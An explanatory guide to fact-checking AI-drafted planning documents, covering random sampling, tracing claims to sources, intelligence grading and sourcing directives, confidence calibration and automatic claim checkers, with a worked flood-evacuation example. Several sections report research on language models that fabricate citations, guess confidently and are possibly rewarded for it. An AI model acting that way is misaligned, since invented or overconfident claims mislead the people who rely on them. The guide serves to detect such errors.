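Checking a few claims at random is a poor way to find a small number of errors, though it is quick and looks fair. Suppose 2 of a draft's 40 claims are false and the officer checks 10 at random. The chance that the first false claim is among the 30 left unchecked is 30/40, and if it is, the chance that the second is too is 29/39. Multiplying these shows that the officer misses both false claims 56% of the time, even if every check is perfect. If a check detects a false claim only 90% of the time, the officer misses both about 60% of the time.

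The officer would have to check 27 claims to have a 90% chance of finding at least one of the two. For the same chance of finding both, the officer would have to check 38, nearly the whole draft.

A clean sample is also weak evidence that the draft is sound. Even if nine of the 40 claims were false, a random sample of ten would include none of them about one time in twenty. Finding an error is more informative, because it is a reason to check the rest or send the draft back. The sample can also reveal mistakes in the officer's ranking. One workable arrangement is to check every claim that could cause serious harm, plus a few of the others at random.

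### Tracing a claim to its source

To confirm that a source exists, the checker should look for it through the library, registry or office that holds it, since a link from the assistant may be as unreliable as the claim. The checker should search for the title and the reference number separately, because a real number can belong to another document. If neither search finds anything, phoning the supposed author is often quicker than searching further, as it would have been for the invented West Ham match.

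Automatic reference checkers can help with published papers, but a "not found" result is only a reason to look further. Badalova and Mayr tried five of them on 104 references, 33 of which had problems. RefChecker caught 32 of the 33 but also flagged 36 of the 71 sound references. HalluCiteChecker flagged only 20 of the sound references but caught only 18 of the bad ones. A genuine but unpublished county file would be missing from the databases these tools search.

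A citation can be correct for an edition that is no longer in force, because headquarters amend orders and paragraphs move or disappear in new editions of regulations. The checker needs the edition that applies on the day of the operation, along with its amendments.

**Does the passage support the claim?** The checker reads the cited paragraph and those around it, and compares the place, date, number, unit and any conditions with those in the claim. The checker also notes whether the author is asserting something or reporting someone else's view. This reading is necessary even when the citation looks correct. *Can Large Language Models Review the Scientific Literature?* (2026) describes work by van Dort and Heuss, who examined the internals of a model that used retrieval. They found that whether the model attached a citation was separable from whether the statement came from the cited passage.

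**Is it still true?** For anything that changes, such as a headcount or a road closure, the checker asks whoever keeps the record whether anything has changed since the information was collected. The date of the information matters more than the date of the document, because a report from September may contain a count from March.

The checker asks whether the document is the original source of the fact. If the document took the fact from an earlier source, the checker goes to that source and asks again. The search ends with a person who saw what happened, an instrument that measured it, or a body whose decision established the fact, such as the authority that sets a bridge's weight limit. If the checker can't trace the fact that far, the register should show where the search stopped.

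Two documents that agree may both have taken the claim from a third, so the checker has to trace the claim in each one to its source before counting their agreement as support.

### Oral, translated and classified sources

The original record of something a person said is a recording or a note made at the time. The note should include the speaker's name and job, the date, the words used, as close to verbatim as possible, and whether the speaker saw what they described or heard about it. Reading the note back to the speaker is a quick way to catch misunderstandings. West Midlands Police could have emailed the Dutch commanders a summary of their video call and asked for corrections. If no note survives, the checker has to ask the speaker again, and the new answer is evidence of what the speaker remembers now.

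When a source has been translated, someone who reads the original language compares the original passage with the claim. They pay particular attention to negatives, dates, place names and official ranks, because mistranslating these can change the meaning without making the English look odd. Having the same assistant translate the passage again is a weak check, because it may repeat its mistake. For an important claim, the person checking it should translate the passage before seeing the assistant's version.

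The person checking the plan may not have permission to read a classified source. A colleague with access then has to make the check and enter the result under their own name. The register can give a reference number that lets authorised readers find the document without revealing its contents. If the reference or the result is itself classified, the row has to go into a register on a suitable network. "Source classified" alone is not a result, because it doesn't show whether anyone has read the document.

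### Circular confirmation

The news coverage of the Chinese ship made circular confirmation possible, and an office's own files can do the same. If the council officer's note, the bus contract and the fire service's plan all repeat the caretaker's figure of 42 residents, a planner may feel sure of it even though only one person counted.

Two reports that each have a one-in-ten chance of being wrong will both be wrong in about one case in a hundred if they are independent. If the second is a copy of the first, both will be wrong in one case in ten, so their agreement adds no evidence.

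AI assistants make circular citations easier to create. For example, a planner might save an assistant's draft on the shared drive, and a month later a colleague's assistant might retrieve it and cite it as a council document. The citation would pass the first few steps of a trace because the document is real and the passage supports the claim. A checker would discover the problem only by asking where the draft got its information. Marking AI drafts and keeping them out of folders the assistants search would prevent some of these cases.

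The same thing is already happening in science, where Zhao and colleagues found a growing number of Google Scholar entries for works that other papers had cited but that they could not link to any real publication. Someone checking a reference might take such an entry as proof that the work exists. The researchers' audit may have been open to the same mistake, because it accepted a title as real if there was consistent evidence that several papers had cited it. If it accepted some invented titles, the estimate of 146,932 is too low.

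### Asking the assistant to confirm its own claim

Asking an assistant "Are you sure?" is the quickest check but one of the weakest. The assistant generates its second answer from text that includes the first, which favors consistency between them. Starting a new conversation removes that influence, but the assistant still has the same training. A second assistant from another company may have been trained on much of the same text, so agreement between the two can also be circular confirmation.

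Jeong came across this problem while collecting research questions that science had not yet answered. When a model had only the original paper's description of a question, it accepted that the question was open and never classified it as answered or of unknown status. When the model had to judge from later evidence, it changed the status of 56.5% of 200 sampled questions.

Giving the model the source helps, but it may still approve claims that the source doesn't fully support. In *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation* (2026), 15 researchers and a model judged whether sources supported claims. They agreed 69% of the time on whether a claim was fully supported. In 85% of the disagreements, the model judged the claim fully supported and the researcher did not. Excluding one system whose claims were hard to interpret raised agreement to 75%.

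It is better to ask the AI for the passage's exact words and page number. The checker can then search the document for those words. If they appear, the checker at least knows which page to read, but if they are missing, the claim needs a full trace.

### Grading sources and information

Military and police intelligence staff often grade a report with a letter for its source and a number for its information. Dragos, in *STANAG 2511*, reproduces the definitions from a NATO standard of January 2003, which NATO has since revised. The grader chooses the letter and the number separately, so the letter and number in each row below are unrelated.

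| Source | Meaning | Information | Meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Completely reliable: tried and trusted | 1 | Confirmed by other sources |
| B | Usually reliable: successful in the past, with some doubt in a particular case | 2 | Probably true: earlier reports make it likely, but the source may not be independent |
| C | Fairly reliable: used occasionally, with some confidence | 3 | Possibly true: too little confirmation, but no conflict with known behaviour |
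| D | Not usually reliable: wrong more often than not | 4 | Doubtful: tends to conflict with earlier reports or behaviour |
| E | Unreliable: has proved unworthy of any confidence | 5 | Improbable: contradicts earlier information or conflicts markedly with known behaviour |
| F | Reliability unknown: no previous use | 6 | Truth unknown: nothing to compare it with |

A report from a usually reliable source can be graded B6 if there is no way to check it, because the source's good record does not make a new statement true. In practice, people tend to give matching grades, such as A1 or C3, which suggests that their opinion of the source affects their opinion of the information.

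The difference between grades 1 and 2 guards against circular confirmation. A grader may give a 1 only when it is certain that the information comes from a different source than the existing reports. If that is in doubt, the highest possible grade is 2, however many reports agree.

The scale doesn't attach numbers to "usually" and "fairly", so two careful graders can disagree. It also gives higher ratings to information that fits expectations, so reports of an enemy doing something new will look doubtful or improbable.

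An AI assistant does not fit naturally into the grading system, because its reliability on one subject is weak evidence of its reliability on another, and it is seldom the original source. It is more useful to grade the document or person behind the assistant's statement. If nobody can find one, F6 is about right. The report on the Chinese ship shows the danger of grading only the last person in the chain, since a special operations analyst might reasonably have been graded B even though a chatbot had supplied the finding.

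### The sourcing rules of US intelligence

Intelligence Community Directive 206 sets out how analysts in US intelligence agencies must show their sources. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence, which oversees the agencies, issued the current version on 22 January 2015, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Intelligence Community Directives*. The directive applies to types of analytic report that the agencies designate, so it does not bind a brigade's plans officer or a police force, but its rules are a good model for a claim register.

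ODNI's directive *Sourcing Requirements for Disseminated Analytic Products* requires analysts to add a numbered endnote whenever they cite a source in the text or a judgment depends on one. The note gives the producer of the information, its date, any page number, an identifier that lets readers find the document, and the classification of both the document and the information taken from it. The note should point to the "most original source" that presents the information in a usable form. An analyst who read about an intercepted message in a summary should normally cite the report of the intercept.

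Analysts also write a source descriptor, a short account of what makes a source more or less believable. It can cover the source's access, expertise and possible bias, and the risk of deliberate deception. If the information is much older than the document, analysts must make that clear in the descriptor. ODNI strongly encourages them to add a statement about the sources as a whole, including which matter most and which conflict. In *ICD 203*, the companion directive on analysis, ODNI also expects analysts to describe the quality and credibility of their sources.

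Several provisions deal with sources that are hard to trace. If an analyst relies on a telephone call, a chat or a web page that may change, the agency must keep a record of it for at least a year. If West Midlands Police had followed such a rule, the inspectors could have seen the notes of the Dutch briefing. In a lower-classification version of a report, analysts can leave out parts of an endnote as long as an authorised reader can still find the source.

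When a crisis or an urgent military operation leaves no time for full sourcing, the directive lets the agency send the report out first, but the agency must reissue it with its sources as soon as feasible and within 30 days. That is reasonable for the historical record but offers little protection to a commander who acts on the report the same evening. Planners who borrow the directive could require sources for at least the life-critical claims before anyone acts on the report.

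A supplementary standard dated 2 December 2024 covers public and commercial information and, according to Federal News Network, material from generative AI. Pangea Research explains that analysts must describe an AI tool in enough detail for readers to judge its contribution, and that the model version, prompt and settings all affect the result. When a data company supplies information it got elsewhere, analysts must also name the original owner. An endnote with these details in the ship report would have shown commanders that they were relying on a chatbot. It is not public whether the rules applied to that report.

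All of this makes a claim easier to check, but a reader still has to open the source cited in the endnote.

### One paragraph of an evacuation plan

The assistant's draft for the invented river town includes this paragraph:

> When the gauge at Mill Bridge reads 3.8 metres, the duty officer will order the evacuation of Weir House. Four 12-tonne buses will take the residents over the bridge to Northfield School, which opened in 1998 and has 80 beds and step-free access. The journey takes 15 minutes. The fire service and the highways department both confirm that the bridge stays open until the river reaches 4.5 metres.

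Kaur, the planning officer, and Osei, a colleague, share the work. The numbers of residents and available buses already have rows from an earlier paragraph. Errors about the gauge, the buses' weight, the journey or the bridge closure could strand people in a flood, so Kaur and Osei check those claims without calculating anything.

They use the formula for the rest, with a detection rate of 0.9 and 15 minutes per check. Kaur guesses that there is a 10% chance the number of beds is wrong and that an error would waste 60 staff-hours, which gives 5.4 hours. Step-free access, at 2% and 40 hours, comes to 0.72 hours, still more than the 15 minutes a check takes. The school's opening date, at 5% and one hour, comes to less than three minutes. Nothing in the plan depends on the date, so Kaur deletes it.

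| Claim | Source given | Check made | Result | Checker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The bridge stays open until the river reaches 4.5 m | Fire service and highways department | Read the bridge engineer's current closure order | False: the bridge closes at 4.1 m | Kaur |
| The fire service confirms this | None | Telephoned the station commander | Unsupported: the station copied the figure from the highways department | Kaur |
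| The highways department confirms this | Email of 3 June | Read the email and telephoned its author | Unsupported: the author copied the figure from last year's draft plan, which gives no source | Kaur |
| Mill Bridge has a gauge | None | Found its live readings on the river agency's website | True | Osei |
| The buses weigh 12 tonnes | Depot's fleet list | Read the list | Unsupported: 12 tonnes is the empty weight, and a full bus weighs 16.5 | Osei |
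| The journey takes 15 minutes | None | Drove the route at 18:00 | False: it took 25 minutes | Osei |
| The school has 80 beds | County shelter list, 2023 | Telephoned the school | Outdated: 50 beds remain | Kaur |
| The school has step-free access | County shelter list, 2023 | Asked the school for current photographs of the entrance and hall | True | Kaur |
| The school opened in 1998 | None | None | Deleted without a check | Kaur |

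Both confirmations of the closing level came from the same unsourced number in an old draft. In the 2021 flood the river rose by 0.2 metres an hour. At that rate, an evacuation order given at 3.8 metres would leave three and a half hours before the bridge closed at the mistaken level of 4.5 metres, but only an hour and a half before it closed at 4.1. Kaur lowers the trigger to 3.4 metres, which restores the three and a half hours. Kaur also has to find 11 more beds, because there are only 50 for 61 residents.

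Whether the bridge can carry a full bus is harder to settle. The draft gives an 18-tonne limit, which a full bus would be under, but the inspection report it cites contains no weight limit. Kaur asks the bridge engineer for the record that sets the limit and leaves the row open, with the engineer's name and a deadline. Until the engineer answers, the plan has no confirmed route for a full bus.

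## What an assistant's stated confidence tells the checker

While waiting for the engineer's record of what Mill Bridge can carry, Kaur could ask the assistant that drafted the plan how sure it is of the 18-tonne limit. It might immediately reply "95%". Such figures are only partly reliable. Low confidence often points to a weak claim, but an assistant can also show high confidence in a claim that it gets wrong every time. Staff therefore can't rely on these figures alone to estimate p, the chance that a claim is wrong, or to decide which claims to check.

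### Four signals of confidence

The most obvious sign of an assistant's confidence is its own wording, such as "I'm fairly sure" or "90%". The model generates these words the same way as the rest of its answer, so there may be no calculation behind the number. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) cites earlier research in which asking a model for its confidence worked less well than reading its internal probabilities.

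Those probabilities are assigned to tokens, which are words or word fragments. For multiple-choice questions, Steyvers and colleagues read the probabilities of the letters A to D and rescaled them to add up to 100%. For short answers, they had the model produce an answer, asked it whether that answer was true or false, and used the probability of "true". Another method averages the log probabilities of all the tokens in an answer.

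A correct answer can have a low token probability because there are several good ways to word it. False answers can also get a high probability because their wording is common, as "18 tonnes" may be for small bridges. Chat assistants do not usually display these probabilities, so most staff never see them.

Anyone can test whether an assistant gives the same answer twice by asking the question again in a new conversation. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday three times, telling it to answer only if it knew. It gave three different dates, all wrong. The differences between the dates showed that the model was guessing, which a single answer would not have shown.

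Agreement between a model's two answers to the same question is weaker evidence than disagreement. In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) put 4,326 short factual questions to four leading models of late 2025. They then had each model answer every question twice and judge whether its answers were consistent. If the model judged them consistent, its first answer counted. Otherwise, the model was treated as declining to answer. The article reports each model's share of right answers, and that share minus its share of wrong answers. The error rates below are the difference between these two figures.

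| Model | Right, asked once | Wrong, asked once | Right, after the agreement test | Wrong, after the agreement test | Share of the surviving answers that were wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% | 28% | 61% | 9% | 13% |
| GPT-5 | 49% | 44% | 42% | 14% | 25% |
| Grok 4 | 49% | 47% | 36% | 15% | 29% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% | 30% | 34% | 20% | 37% |

The test removed between a third and two thirds of the errors, along with some right answers. Between one in eight and more than one in three of the remaining answers were still wrong. The questions were obscure and the models are no longer current, so the exact rates will not carry over to a staff office. But some wrong answers will probably still pass the test there, because a model that has learned something false tends to repeat it.

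An assistant can also signal low confidence by declining to answer. A model can learn to write "I don't know", or software can withhold any answer whose score falls below a threshold. *Can a Model Catch Its Own Hallucinations for Free?* (2026) describes small open models that researchers trained to decline questions on which their token probabilities were low. For every right answer lost this way, the models avoided about seven wrong ones. A checker can therefore learn something useful from a refusal, but not from the fact that a model answered if that model hardly ever declines.

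All four signals of confidence fail when the retrieved document is wrong. An assistant that retrieves the county's old shelter list will write that Northfield School has 80 beds, give that number a high token probability, repeat it in every new conversation and have no reason to decline to answer. Its confidence may accurately reflect the list, but the school now has only 50 beds.

### Measuring calibration

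Calibration is how closely stated confidence matches the share of claims that prove true. Suppose an assistant marks 50 claims as 90% certain. The staff would expect 5 to be false, but they check all 50 against primary sources and find that 12 are. The other 38, or 76%, are true, so the assistant's stated confidence is 14 points too high.

Fifty claims are enough to show that something is wrong with the marking. If each claim independently had a 90% chance of being true, twelve or more of the fifty would be false only about three times in a thousand. The sample is too small to estimate precisely how often claims marked this way are true, and the rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 64% to 88%.

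A common summary measure is the expected calibration error. The analyst sorts claims into groups by stated confidence, takes the gap between confidence and accuracy in each group, and averages the gaps, weighting each by the size of its group:

ECE = Σ (claims in the group ÷ all claims) × |average confidence − share true|

Suppose the same assistant marked another 30 claims as 60% certain and 21 of them (70%) were true. The gap in that group is 10 points, and the overall error is (50/80 × 14) + (30/80 × 10) = 12.5 points. The measure counts only the size of each gap, so it doesn't show that the assistant was overconfident in the first group and underconfident in the second.

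When a checker is deciding which claims to look at first, calibration matters less than whether false claims get lower confidence marks than true ones. An assistant that marked every claim 76%, and was right 76% of the time, would be perfectly calibrated, but its marks would not help the checker choose between claims. The usual measure of how well marks separate true claims from false ones is the AUC, the area under a curve that plots detections against false alarms. It equals the chance that a randomly chosen true claim has a higher mark than a randomly chosen false one. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect.

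In the example, 59 of the 80 claims are true and 21 are false, which makes 1,239 pairs of one true and one false claim. The true claim has the higher mark in 342 pairs, the lower mark in 252, and the same mark in 645. Counting each tie as half gives an AUC of 0.54. Of the claims marked 90%, 24% are false, compared with 30% of those marked 60%, so sorting the claims by mark would save the staff very little time.

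Token probabilities do better than that. Steyvers and colleagues measured AUCs of about 0.75 for GPT-3.5 and PaLM2 on multiple-choice questions and 0.78 for a version of GPT-4o on trivia. The six small models in *Can a Model Catch Its Own Hallucinations for Free?* scored between 0.73 and 0.86. At an AUC of 0.75, a false claim still ranks above or ties with a true one in about a quarter of true-false pairs.

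An office can measure how well its own assistant's stated confidence predicts accuracy by adding a column for it to the claim register. The office has to check some high-confidence claims at random, or the register will show only how the doubtful ones turned out. It also has to restart the count with each new model version.

### Why models guess

Kalai and colleagues, most of whom worked at OpenAI, explain overconfidence in two steps. The first concerns pretraining, when a model learns to predict text. They imagine using the model to sort valid statements from plausible errors, and prove that a model with well-calibrated probabilities will generate errors at least about twice as often as it misclassifies statements. Writing a correct answer is harder than recognising one because it requires rejecting every wrong alternative.

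Some facts, such as a person's birthday or the weight limit of a small bridge, follow no pattern from which a model could work them out. A guess is likely to be wrong, since a birthday has 364 wrong dates for each right one. The share of these facts that appear exactly once in the training text is a rough lower limit on the model's error rate for them. If 20% of the birthdays in the text appear only once, the model should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong after pretraining, even if the text contains no errors. The reasoning goes back to Alan Turing, who used the number of things seen once in a sample to estimate how much the sample had missed.

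Developers then train the model further, partly to reduce such errors, but most tests encourage guessing. They give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". A model with a 20% chance of being right therefore earns 0.2 points on average by guessing and none by declining. Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular tests and found that nine gave no credit for declining and the tenth gave partial credit. *The Missing "I Don't Know"* (2026) finds the same in four other well-known tests, though it notes that the argument is weaker for open-ended questions, where a blind guess is almost never right.

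Ranking models by accuracy alone can put the less reliable one first. On the same set of factual questions, OpenAI's o4-mini scores slightly higher on accuracy than GPT-5-mini. But o4-mini answers nearly everything and gets more than three quarters wrong, while GPT-5-mini declines often and makes far fewer errors. A company that chose by accuracy would pick o4-mini, the worse model for a planning staff.

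The proposed remedy is to penalise wrong answers and state the penalty in the question. If a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong answer loses L points and declining scores zero, a model with a chance q of being right has an expected score of q − (1 − q)L. This is above zero only when q is greater than L/(1 + L), so answering is worthwhile only if the chance of being right is above 75% for a penalty of 3, or above 90% for a penalty of 9. In the 2026 experiment, the models declined more often as the stated penalty rose, but at penalties of 3 and 9 all four scored below zero and would have done better to decline every question. A planner who puts such a rule into a request should get fewer guesses, but many will remain.

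Search reduces errors, but when it finds nothing useful, a test that gives no credit for declining to answer still rewards guessing.

Ackermann and Emanuilov (2025), in *Incentives or Ontology?*, object that the cause is the design of the models. On their account, a language model has to continue the text and cannot detect when it has gone beyond its training data, and its probabilities reflect how common a wording is rather than whether it is true. Changing the rewards would alter how often a model guesses but not why. They propose an outside program that checks each answer against a structured database and blocks any that fail. They report that it blocked every false answer in their tests.

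They are right that a high probability is not evidence of truth, as the shelter list shows. Their stronger claim, that a model contains nothing to guide a decision to decline, is hard to reconcile with AUCs of 0.75 and above. Their database works only for facts that someone has entered and kept up to date. A county with such a database for its bridges and school halls would have little need to ask an assistant about them.

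Others argue that errors are inevitable. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) cites a proof by Xu and colleagues that no language model can be free of hallucinations on all inputs. Kalai and colleagues reply that a program would never hallucinate if it answered only from a calculator and a fixed list of answers, and otherwise said "I don't know". The disagreement is partly about definitions, since Xu's team requires the right output every time and Kalai's team does not count declining to answer as an error.

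The incentive explanation also lacks direct proof. In *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?*, Naboulsi (2026) compared versions of the same open models before and after the later stages of training, using 900 questions on US case law, science and medicine. The share of fabricated citations rose from 4.8% to 56.7%. Some of these rates are probably too high, because the AI judge sometimes failed to find works that exist. Before collecting data, Naboulsi had predicted that the increase would be greatest where the incentive to fabricate was strongest, but it was not. Naboulsi concludes "possibly, but not proven", since models that have only learned to follow instructions might also invent a citation when asked for one.

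In the same experiment, asking for citations raised fabrication in the fully trained models. Tests with a control prompt for longer answers, without the request for citations, showed that length did not explain most of the increase. A planner who adds "give your sources" to a request may therefore get more invented sources, at least from a model without search.

Human ratings, as well as tests, may teach a model to sound sure. According to *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025), the people who rate answers during training often prefer confident, fluent ones to hedged ones.

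### Results for models of 2026

Newer models tend to make fewer errors, but they do not all decline to answer more often. In June 2026, Anthropic reported that Sonnet 5 hallucinated markedly less than Sonnet 4.6. Its July report on Opus 5 described "a surprising number of cases" in which the model confidently gave an answer it was unsure about. In September, Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1 declined factual questions less often than Mythos 5 when it had no documents to consult. It gave more right answers and more wrong ones, and its net score was slightly lower. An office used to the older model's caution would have had to reassess how far to trust an answer.

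*Honesty & Hallucinations*, a summary of Anthropic's results for the earlier Mythos Preview, gives a more encouraging example. In a 12-language test of facts from Wikipedia articles that existed in only one language, the model answered 12.1% of questions incorrectly, the lowest rate of the models compared. It tended to answer that it was unsure.

Published figures on how often a model declines to answer are easy to misread. The blog Live in the Future reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.5, released in April 2026, had 57% accuracy and an 86% "hallucination rate" on a knowledge test by the firm Artificial Analysis. The 86% is a share of the 43% of questions that the model did not get right, so the model answered about 37% of all questions wrongly and declined about 6%. Roughly four in ten of the answers it gave were wrong. The test uses hard questions, and a planner asking about a well-known regulation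 would see a much lower error rate.

These results measure how often models answer and how often they are right. A model could improve on both measures while its stated percentages remained worthless, so the results don't show whether claims that a 2026 model marks "90%" are true nine times in ten.

### What readers make of confident answers

A model's probabilities can help a checker only if they reach the checker in some form. Steyvers and colleagues tested whether they do by showing 301 people in the United States an assistant's answers to 40 questions each and asking them to estimate the chance that each answer was right. In the first experiment, 122 of them read the assistant's ordinary explanations. Their estimates separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUC of about 0.59 to 0.60, barely better than chance, compared with 0.75 to 0.78 for the models' own probabilities. They also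 greatly overestimated how reliable the answers to the multiple-choice questions were.

The other 179 people read explanations that varied in length and began with "I am not sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am sure". The wording had a strong effect, and people trusted the hedged answers less. Long explanations also raised people's confidence, but didn't help them tell right answers from wrong ones. For GPT-3.5, the median length was 115 words for long explanations and 34 for short ones. The AUC was 0.54 for long explanations and 0.57 when people saw only the answer and how sure the assistant was. A planner who finds a detailed paragraph more convincing than a single line may be responding only to its length.

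The researchers then selected the cases in which the wording happened to match the model's internal probability, such as "I am not sure" when the probability was low. In those cases, people's estimates were more accurate and better separated right answers from wrong ones. Hedging therefore helps when it reflects the model's internal probability. Ordinary assistants don't guarantee that match, because a developer or user can get a model to write "I am sure" by asking it to.

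Matching the assistant's wording to its probabilities improved people's estimates but not their answers. In the multiple-choice experiments, people also answered the questions themselves, and they chose the assistant's answer 82% of the time. When they chose a different answer, they were right 33% of the time, while the assistant was right on 39% of those questions. Most had no special knowledge of the subjects and nothing to consult, so a warning gave them reason to doubt an answer but didn't help them find a better one. The models in the study are old, but readers still have this limitation. A planner who sees "I am not sure" beside a weight limit still needs the engineer's record to check the figure.

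Some software could highlight doubtful passages instead of hedging them in words. Steyvers and colleagues did not test highlighting, so their findings on wording may not apply to it. Highlighting would show which part of a sentence is in doubt, but it could also make the rest of the page look checked. The figure of 80 beds from the shelter list would almost certainly not be highlighted.

People who encounter AI errors often trust the tools as much as before. Ryser, Allwein and Schlippe (2025), in *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations*, surveyed 192 people, mostly in Germany and Switzerland, about their use of ChatGPT and similar tools. Nearly half (49%) said that hallucinations had left their trust unchanged, while 20% reported a small loss and 31% a large one. Only 11% described adjusting their trust to what was at stake. Among those who had noticed hallucinations, more than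 half said they had recognised them by their poor quality, which suggests that they missed the well-written ones. These are self-reports, and people may behave differently at work.

### Likelihood and confidence in Directive 203

US intelligence agencies have long had to tell readers how sure they are. Intelligence Community Directive 203, ODNI's *Analytic Standards* (2015), gives analysts seven degrees of likelihood, each with two permitted terms and a percentage range.

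| Term | Alternative | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Almost no chance | Remote | 1–5% |
| Very unlikely | Highly improbable | 5–20% |
| Unlikely | Improbable | 20–45% |
| Roughly even chance | Roughly even odds | 45–55% |
| Likely | Probable | 55–80% |
| Very likely | Highly probable | 80–95% |
| Almost certain | Nearly certain | 95–99% |

The directive strongly encourages analysts to use terms from only one column. Analysts who mix columns must state that the paired terms mean the same thing. The scale stops at 99%, so it has no term for certainty.

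Likelihood is the chance that something is true or will happen. Confidence depends on the basis for that judgment, including the quantity and quality of the sources, the logic and the analyst's understanding of the subject. Analysts are not allowed to put a confidence level and a degree of likelihood in the same sentence, because readers confuse them. The river town's duty officer might write: "The river is likely to reach 3.4 metres tonight. We have low confidence in this judgment because the only forecast was issued before the afternoon's rain." A commander who read only the first sentence would not know that one new forecast could overturn it. Confidence can also be high when likelihood is not, as in the judgment that a fair coin has an even chance of landing heads.

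The confidence levels are the weaker half of the system. The National Intelligence University notes that the directive never defined them, so analysts and agencies have used them inconsistently. "High confidence" from one office may rest on less evidence than "moderate confidence" from another. ODNI also requires analysts to explain the causes of their uncertainty. That explanation is more useful to a checker than the label because it shows what to look up.

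An assistant's "90% sure" mixes how likely an event is with how strong the evidence is, so the checker can't tell whether the assistant found strong evidence for a probable event or weak evidence that happened to point one way. Telling the assistant to use the directive's terms would make its wording consistent, but nobody would have tested whether the things it called "very likely" came true 80 to 95% of the time. The terms are also of little use for facts already on record. For example, a bridge engineer who has the closure order should write that the bridge will close at 4.1 metres, without adding "probably".

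### Using confidence to set the order of checks

Low confidence is a reason to move a claim up the list. Suppose Kaur puts the chance of error in a minor claim at 2%, and an error would waste five staff-hours. A check with a 90% chance of catching the error would save 0.09 hours on average, less than the 0.25 hours it takes, so Kaur would skip it. If the assistant then gives a different answer in a new conversation, Kaur might raise the chance of error to 30%. The expected saving becomes 1.35 hours, so the check is worth making.

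High confidence should not lower a claim's priority for checking unless the office has measured how reliable the assistant's confidence markings are and an error would do little harm. It never replaces a source, so neither "the assistant was 95% sure" nor "source classified" belongs in the result column of the register.

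## Software that compares claims with sources

Kaur and Osei checked their paragraph by reading documents, phoning people and driving the route. Software could have done some of the reading. A claim checker compares a draft with a set of documents and flags claims the documents do not support. It is fast enough to run on a whole plan, including claims staff would not have time to check by hand.

These programs split the text into claims, find a passage for each one, judge whether the passage supports the claim, and report the result. FActScore did this in 2023 for AI-written biographies, with Wikipedia as its source. Newer checkers use stronger models and other kinds of documents, but an error at any step can still make the verdict wrong.

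### From draft to verdict

Splitting a text into claims takes several steps. To build the test of automatic fact-checkers in *Rethinking the Evaluation of LLM Fact-Checkers*, Niwa, Yamada and colleagues (2026) had a language model divide each sentence into single statements and replace pronouns with names. The model then restored missing times, causes and comparisons, added any unstated context that each statement depended on, and checked that the result was specific enough to verify.

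With this treatment, "They can cross it when empty" might become "The depot's buses can cross Mill Bridge when empty." If the software drops "when empty", it will check a claim the draft never made. The software can also skip a claim altogether, and no later step will recover it. *Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims* (2025) suggests testing for lost context by checking whether restoring it changes the verdict.

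To find a passage, the software opens the cited document or, if there is no citation, searches the collection. Niwa and colleagues measured how much harder it is to check a claim when the model must also find the passage. They tested six models on 1,738 claims from AI answers to questions about misleading social media posts in Japan. Human annotators had labelled each claim as supported, refuted or lacking enough evidence. The models' scores give equal weight to the three labels, and 1 is perfect. When given the deciding passage, the models scored between 0.691 and 0.770. When they had to find it among up to ten web pages, they scored between 0.458 and 0.705. GPT-5.1's score fell by about 0.07, nearly all of it because the model had to read a longer extract instead of a single passage.

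With no documents at all, GPT-5.1 scored only 0.549. Ren and colleagues likewise found that models judging answers without sources were not reliable enough for practical use. Some designs nevertheless skip the search when the model is confident. In *Mitigating LLM Hallucinations through Domain-Grounded Tiered Retrieval*, Haque, Mehdi and colleagues (2026) propose doing this to save time. That is a poor choice for planners because it leaves confident errors unchecked. Their system also had persistent trouble with questions based on a false premise. Asked how many residents crossed Mill Bridge in the 2019 exercise, such a system might look for a number without checking whether the exercise took place.

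The software's verdict on a claim depends heavily on what counts as support. *Verifiable by Construction* reports a clinical test in which Claude Opus 5 gave quotations for 645 claims. The quotations fully supported 37.8% of the claims and at least partly supported 99.7%, so a checker that accepts partial support would have passed nearly all of them. Planners should set the software to count partial support as a failure.

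Claims that something is absent are especially hard to check. In a legal example from *GANDR* (Qian, Wang and colleagues, 2026), an assistant stated that a contract did not address ownership of intellectual property, and cited a clause about sharing revenue. The checker reasonably marked the claim as unsupported by that clause, but no single clause could have shown that the whole contract did not address the subject. A planning claim such as "No roadworks are planned on the route" has the same problem.

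Extra context can also mislead a checker. When Niwa and colleagues gave one small open model the question and the full answer along with the claim, it marked 93% of claims as supported, up from 54%, even though it was instructed to judge only the claim. GPT-5.1 and Sonnet 5 were much less affected. All six models did worse on claims that directly answered the question than on side details. Sonnet 5 judged 77% of the side details correctly but only 67% of the main claims, so an overall score can overstate a checker's accuracy on the most important claims.

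A useful report shows each claim beside its verdict, the passage, the page and the date of the document. It also separates claims that a source contradicts from claims for which the software found nothing. Letting the software rewrite whatever it flags is risky. Qian and colleagues tried this on 185 legal questions, using one copy of a model to write answers and another to check them. In the normal version, an answer was ready once it passed a simple format check. When it had to pass the checker's review instead, the system rewrote almost every answer, and the share of answers that were right and had only valid citations fell from 70.8% to 48.1%.

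### Missing and outdated sources

When the right document is missing from the collection, a true claim and an invented one can get the same result. For *LLMPEDIA*, Saeed and Razniewski (2026) had models write about 1.3 million encyclopedia articles from memory and checked a sample of the claims against Wikipedia and selected websites. The sources supported 68.4% of the claims and neither supported nor contradicted 30.5%. That 30.5% probably included both obscure facts and inventions, which the check could not distinguish.

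Planning offices probably have many such claims, because much of the information they need is in a colleague's notebook or was never written down. In the river town, the engineer's order gives the closing level of Mill Bridge as 4.1 metres. If nobody has loaded that order, the software will find no support for the figure, even though it is correct. A "not found" result is therefore a reason to trace the claim by hand rather than delete it.

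An outdated source does more harm, because a claim that matches it passes the check, as the claim of 80 beds at Northfield School would. Niwa and colleagues found that the answers to 46% of their questions could change over time. Three of the six models scored significantly differently when told which date to judge by. But no instruction can supply a newer count that is missing from the files. Staff have to remove superseded editions from the collection and check the source's date even when the software supports the claim.

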